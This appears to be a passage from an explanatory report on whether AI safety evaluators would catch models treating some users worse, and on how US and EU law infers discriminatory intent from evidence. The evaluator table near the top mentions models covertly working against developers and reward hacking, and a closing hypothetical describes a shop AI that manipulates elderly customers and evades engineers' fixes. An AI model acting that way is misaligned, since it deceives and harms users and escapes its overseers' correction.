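In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen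 the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

### Whether evaluators examine the treatment of users

None of these arrangements lists unequal treatment of users as a subject. OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, but the rules that sort customers mostly apply in the finished product.

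| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | What it could reveal about unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A model that disadvantages some users against OpenAI's wishes |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Signs that a user's traits affect the answers, if it looks for them |
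| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models | Side effects of training |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | Whether the tests it reviews compare classes of users |

Most of this work tests whether models disobey their developers. If OpenAI told a model to give one class of users worse answers and the model complied, Apollo's tests for subversion wouldn't flag it, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted.

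METR's role at Anthropic could be wider. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the scheme in September, he wrote that embedded evaluators should verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Forethought recommends a pledge against undisclosed interventions. If Anthropic made that pledge, METR could treat a hidden limit as a broken commitment. Without it, it is unclear whether METR would count a secret rule about some customers as a safety matter.

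An evaluator with enough access could investigate more directly by listing every prompt, classifier and routing rule in the live product that depends on who the user is or what they ask about, then checking which of them the company has disclosed. It could publish the number of undisclosed rules, the classes of users they affected and how much worse the answers became, without revealing the exact triggers.

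The rules on conversations with staff would still be an obstacle. Apollo's team could publish what an analyst told them about a ticket like the one in the old-phone case only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

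## How courts and equality bodies infer intent from the evidence

Companies seldom write down that they want to disadvantage a class of users, so US courts usually have to infer intent from other facts. Under European equality law, courts largely avoid the question of intent because the company has to prove that it did not discriminate once the evidence looks suspicious enough.

Neither system protects owners of old phones as such, so this section uses another invented case. An employer uses a trained model to choose which job applicants to interview. Of 4,000 applicants who meet the job's requirements, half of them women, the model selects 30% of the men and 23% of the women. In March an analyst reports the gap to her manager. He leaves the model running until September because retraining it would cost money.

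### iTutorGroup's age limits

An explicit rule is the easiest evidence to use. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software had rejected more than 200 people this way. According to HR Dive, one woman applied with her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she submitted an otherwise identical application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

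Her two applications were a matched test with a single pair. By themselves they could have had an innocent explanation, such as a sudden shortage of tutors. An age cut-off in the code would be harder to explain innocently, because different ages for women and men are unlikely to be set by mistake.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000. According to the EEOC, the settlement also bars the company from asking applicants for their birth dates if it ever resumes hiring in the US. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) treated the case as one about AI. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the EEOC had described only a program that read a birth date and applied a cut-off. The case also ended without any major ruling on hiring technology, as JD Supra noted, so it gives later courts little guidance.

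A plaintiff who finds a rule that explicitly treats a class differently doesn't have to prove hostility. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery maker that barred women who could have children from jobs involving lead. The company wanted to protect unborn children, but the policy was still intentional discrimination because it sorted workers by sex.

### Why a trained model seldom has such a rule

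The employer in the hiring case never wrote a rule about women, but its model learned from past hiring decisions and combines thousands of details, any of which may be loosely linked to sex. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental hiring model at Amazon had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers corrected this but couldn't be sure that the model wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually dropped the project.

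A plaintiff would have a better argument if the company had given its model each applicant's sex. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Los Angeles water and power department could not make female employees pay more towards their pensions, even though women live longer on average. A true statistical pattern did not justify treating individuals according to their sex. A model that uses sex to improve its predictions treats applicants much as the department treated its employees, so its owner might be liable for disparate treatment regardless of what anyone intended. Courts have not settled this, and few employers would give a hiring model such an obvious input.

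### Does the employer's explanation hold up?

When someone has no direct evidence of intent, US courts often follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). In a hiring case, the applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for a job she was qualified for and didn't get it, and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. This rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The employer then has to give a lawful reason for the rejection, but doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason. Finally, the applicant has to persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination.

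AI makes the final step harder. The employer can answer that the applicant scored 58 and needed 60. The log will match, and the recruiter may know nothing else about her. This answer is true but doesn't explain why the model gave her a low score. Many appeals courts also ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if the reason was mistaken.

The analyst's report weakens this defence. The manager knew from March that the scores might be unfair to women, so a jury could doubt that he honestly relied on them. It could then infer discrimination, though the law doesn't require it to. The manager also has another explanation, the cost of retraining, and the applicant would have to discredit that too.

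### When numbers suggest intent

Statistics can support a claim that an employer discriminates routinely. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs, which were long-distance. Only 13 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or Hispanic. The government had to show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", and it supported the figures with testimony about more than 40 incidents. Once a plaintiff proves such a pattern, the court presumes that each member of the group who applied was a victim, unless the employer can show otherwise.

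The result can depend on the estimate used for comparison, as in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year. The district, near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. The table compares the 15 Black hires with two estimates of the expected number. A standard deviation is roughly how far such a count usually varies by chance.

| Area from which the district could recruit | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
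|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court considered chance a doubtful explanation when the number of Black teachers hired differed from the expected number by more than two or three standard deviations. But St. Louis was trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from nearby Hazelwood, so the Court sent the case back to determine whether the comparison should include the city's teachers.

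In the hiring case, the gap between men and women is about five standard deviations. The software applies the same method to everyone, so whatever it does is standard operating procedure. But statistics are evidence of intent only when they rule out other explanations. If chance can't explain why human managers almost never promote Black drivers, prejudice is a likely cause. When a trained model makes the decisions, the employer can reply that the model copied past decisions without anyone noticing. After March the employer can no longer say that nobody noticed, but the gap still isn't evidence of why the manager left the model running.

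### Circumstantial evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard list of evidence of discriminatory intent in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for low-cost housing. The Court told judges to consider how much more heavily a decision affects one group than others, its historical background, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time.

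The developer lost. The refusal arguably affected minorities more, because they made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing. But the village had zoned the land for single-family homes since 1959, officials followed the usual procedure, and the minutes were almost entirely about zoning. The Court wrote that it would have been "a far different case" if the village had suddenly changed the zoning on learning of the plans.

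Unequal impact is rarely enough by itself to prove intent. The US Supreme Court gave *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960) as an exception. Alabama had redrawn the boundary of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided shape, which removed nearly all of the city's Black voters and no white ones.

*Arlington Heights* was a constitutional case, but courts also use its list in cases under discrimination statutes. In an AI case, tickets, launch reviews and the code's change history replace the village's minutes. Suppose the employer normally pauses any model that fails a fairness test, but the manager kept this one running and asked the analyst not to put her findings in writing. A jury could infer that he had something to hide. If he had treated her report like any other bug report and put it in a long queue, the six-month delay would be much weaker evidence.

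### "Because of" or "in spite of"

Proving that a company knew about a harm is easier than proving that it wanted the harm, and US law treats the two differently. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans lifetime priority over non-veterans for civil service jobs if they passed the exam. Fewer than 2% of women in the state were veterans, so the rule kept most women out of the better jobs. The Court agreed that legislators must have known this, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

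By that test, the manager in the hiring case did not discriminate intentionally, because he kept the model to save money, in spite of the harm to women. He would have discriminated intentionally if he had kept it because he expected women to leave when they had children.

The word "reaffirmed" helps plaintiffs a little, because they can point to the decision in March to keep the model even if its launch was innocent. The Court also accepted that a strong inference of intent can arise when harm to a group is inevitable, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In the Massachusetts case, the state's open policy of helping veterans weighed against that inference, as did the fact that the rule also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men.

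The price of a fix may therefore be important evidence of intent. If retraining would cost $500,000, the manager could believably have delayed it to save money. But if the analyst offered him a corrected model that was equally accurate and ready to use, cost would hardly explain his refusal, and a jury could more easily infer that he wanted fewer women.

### The burden of proof in Europe

Under EU law, treating someone worse because of a protected trait is direct discrimination, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

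The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not break the law, whereas an American employer under *McDonnell Douglas* only has to offer a reason.

Opacity can help create a presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish manufacturer earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same pay grades, and workers couldn't find out how the company calculated individual supplements. The EU Court of Justice held that if figures for a relatively large number of workers show that women earn less, an employer with an opaque pay system must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, an employer could defeat every claim by keeping its method secret. The same reasoning suits an AI system that nobody can explain, although the case was about pay.

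A refusal to disclose information can also help support a presumption of discrimination. In *Kelly* (2011), a man whom University College Dublin had rejected for a master's course wanted details of the other applicants. The Court held that he had no right to them, but that national courts must make sure a refusal doesn't undermine the protection against discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, twice failed to get an interview for a software job she was qualified for. The company wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else or on what basis. The Court held that she had no right to that information either, but that a complete refusal could be one of the facts supporting the presumption.

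A woman in Germany whom the hiring model rejected would therefore not have to prove what the manager wanted. She could rely on the selection rates and the employer's silence, though silence is only one factor, and the employer would then have to justify the model. Its justification would be weak if the analyst's report had identified a fairer model. EU equality directives cover sex and ethnic origin in both employment and services, but age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment, so some claimants have less protection as customers than as workers.

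### Meta's job advertisements

In 2025 two European equality bodies found that Meta's advertising algorithm discriminated by sex. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which had advertised real jobs on Facebook. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group specified only an audience of adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Meta's algorithm decided which of them saw each advertisement.

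MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. In an earlier British test, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Global Witness asked Facebook to explain those results in 2021, which gave the company early notice of the problem, but it received no explanation.

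All the advertisements had the same audience settings, so an excess of men or women on Facebook can't explain both results. But the tests couldn't establish why the algorithm split the audience. Global Witness had to choose a campaign objective, and it chose one that shows advertisements to the people most likely to click. Men may click on mechanics' jobs more often. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a study in which researchers ran the same job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn. Only Facebook's audiences differed significantly by sex. This suggests that the split is avoidable, although the two sites have different users.

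The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated against Facebook users in the Netherlands. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, the tests created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise it. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that Meta had acknowledged that a user's gender could be part of the algorithm. The complainants did not have to show how much weight the algorithm gave to gender, or that anyone at Meta wanted the result.

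On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and report back within three months, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Meta rejected the French decision and said it was assessing its options. It declined to comment to CNN on the Dutch decision. In 2023 it responded to the tests by pointing out that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That is a weak answer, because Global Witness had not targeted by gender and the audiences were still skewed by gender.

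Neither decision is legally binding. Experts cited by Dotto say that judges will have to consider the Institute's findings if the Dutch complainants go to court. The Défenseur can publicise a company's refusal to follow its recommendations but cannot fine the company.

According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025), the Dutch Institute decided in 2023 that the dating app Breeze was justified in suspecting that its own matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and that Breeze had to prevent this. A company that learns its model serves an ethnic group worse may therefore have a duty to act under Dutch law, even if it did not intend the disparity.

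### Claims that need no intent

American plaintiffs who can't prove intent may still have a disparate-impact claim. In the hiring case, the employer would have to show that the model is related to the job and necessary for its business, and could still lose if it had refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. The manager's decision in March would then matter whatever his motive. But federal employment law allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only for intentional discrimination, so a disparate-impact claim may bring little more than back pay and a court order.

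Consumer law offers another route. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta, alleging that its algorithm steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The group also alleged that Meta told users it chose ads for their relevance and value without disclosing that race played a part. Judge Yvonne Williams let the case proceed in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A misleading statement or omission can violate the city's consumer law even if it wasn't deliberate and nobody was misled.

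Williams noted the allegation that Meta "knowingly employs" the algorithm, but she analysed only disparate impact. Brody, who previously led the legal team that developed the case, reads the ruling as also accepting a claim of intentional discrimination, but that reading is generous. The ruling is weak support for the view that knowingly using a biased system amounts to intent. Williams also had to assume that the allegations were true, and they remain unproved.

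Brody compares the deception claim to two 1968 Federal Trade Commission decisions, which found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. In such a case, concealing the discrimination is itself unlawful.

In the EU, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using dark patterns. A claimant can rely on what the design does to users without proving why the company chose it.

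The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam under the DSA. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed that didn't rely on profiling, but the option was hard to find and the apps kept switching them back. In October 2025 the court treated the resetting as a dark pattern, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed but changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

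By the same reasoning, a platform might break the rule if its app kept returning some users to a weaker AI model after they had chosen a better one. The rule would be less useful against a chatbot that secretly gave some users worse answers, because it covers interface design. It also may not cover ChatGPT, because it applies to online platforms and the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

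### The federal retreat

US agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to abandon this form of liability as far as the law allows. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. People who had complained could still sue, but they would have to pay for their own lawyers and experts and do without the EEOC's power to demand records before a lawsuit.

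The effect varies by statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main law on employment discrimination, in 1991, so a president can't remove it by order. Title VI governs recipients of federal money, and a 2001 Supreme Court ruling bars private plaintiffs from bringing disparate-impact claims under it. They therefore couldn't take over enforcement when the Justice Department dropped disparate-impact liability under that law.

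Age claims by job applicants are less certain. HR Dive (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin allowed them in *Mobley v. Workday*, the case over hiring software, although two federal appeals courts had ruled that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants in this way. A rejected applicant's chances may therefore depend on where they sue.

States can fill some of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, whether or not they intended it. Brody urges state attorneys general to use their consumer protection laws too, because unfair-practices claims have a different legal test and may survive if courts further restrict disparate-impact claims.

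### Whose intent counts

If the manager in the hiring case only wanted to save money, no human intended to harm women. Those who think only human purpose should count as intent can point out that every model serves some groups worse than others. A company that tests its model on forty groups will probably find several gaps and won't be able to fix them all at once. If knowing about a gap counted as intending it, the companies that tested most carefully would be the easiest to convict of deliberate discrimination, and others would learn not to test.

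Correcting a disparity can also create legal risk. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had intentionally discriminated when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. An employer may discard test results because of race only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. A company that hesitates to correct its model may fear a lawsuit from the group that the correction would disadvantage.

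The opposing argument is that a company that leaves a model running continues to choose its results. In one related area, US law already treats knowledge and inaction as enough for liability. Since 1999, schools that receive federal money have been liable for sex discrimination if they know about severe harassment among students and are deliberately indifferent to it. Justice Marshall argued similarly in his *Feeney* dissent that, because evidence of private motives is rare, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice of a rule when the rule's foreseeable harm falls very unevenly.

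A more radical proposal is to consider the system's own goals when inferring intent. Suppose a shop's AI, told to maximise profit, learns that elderly customers seldom compare prices and begins to hide cheaper offers from them. When engineers block one method, it finds another. If a salesman did this, a court would call it intentional and could hold his employer responsible even if the directors knew nothing. The company should be no less responsible when software does the same thing.

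Courts have been reluctant to go that far. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The court examined what the programmer had known and expected to decide whether the seller had known that the buyers were making a mistake. But the software followed fixed rules, and the trial judge had suggested that the law might need to develop for an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

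It would be hard to prove that such an AI intended to disadvantage a class of users. Its stated reasons may be false, and a gap that looks purposeful may be a side effect of training. Marshall's proposal is more practical because it would keep the definition of intent and shift only the burden of proof. After receiving the analyst's report, the employer would have to show that the cost of retraining was the real reason it left the model running, and it has the records to do so.
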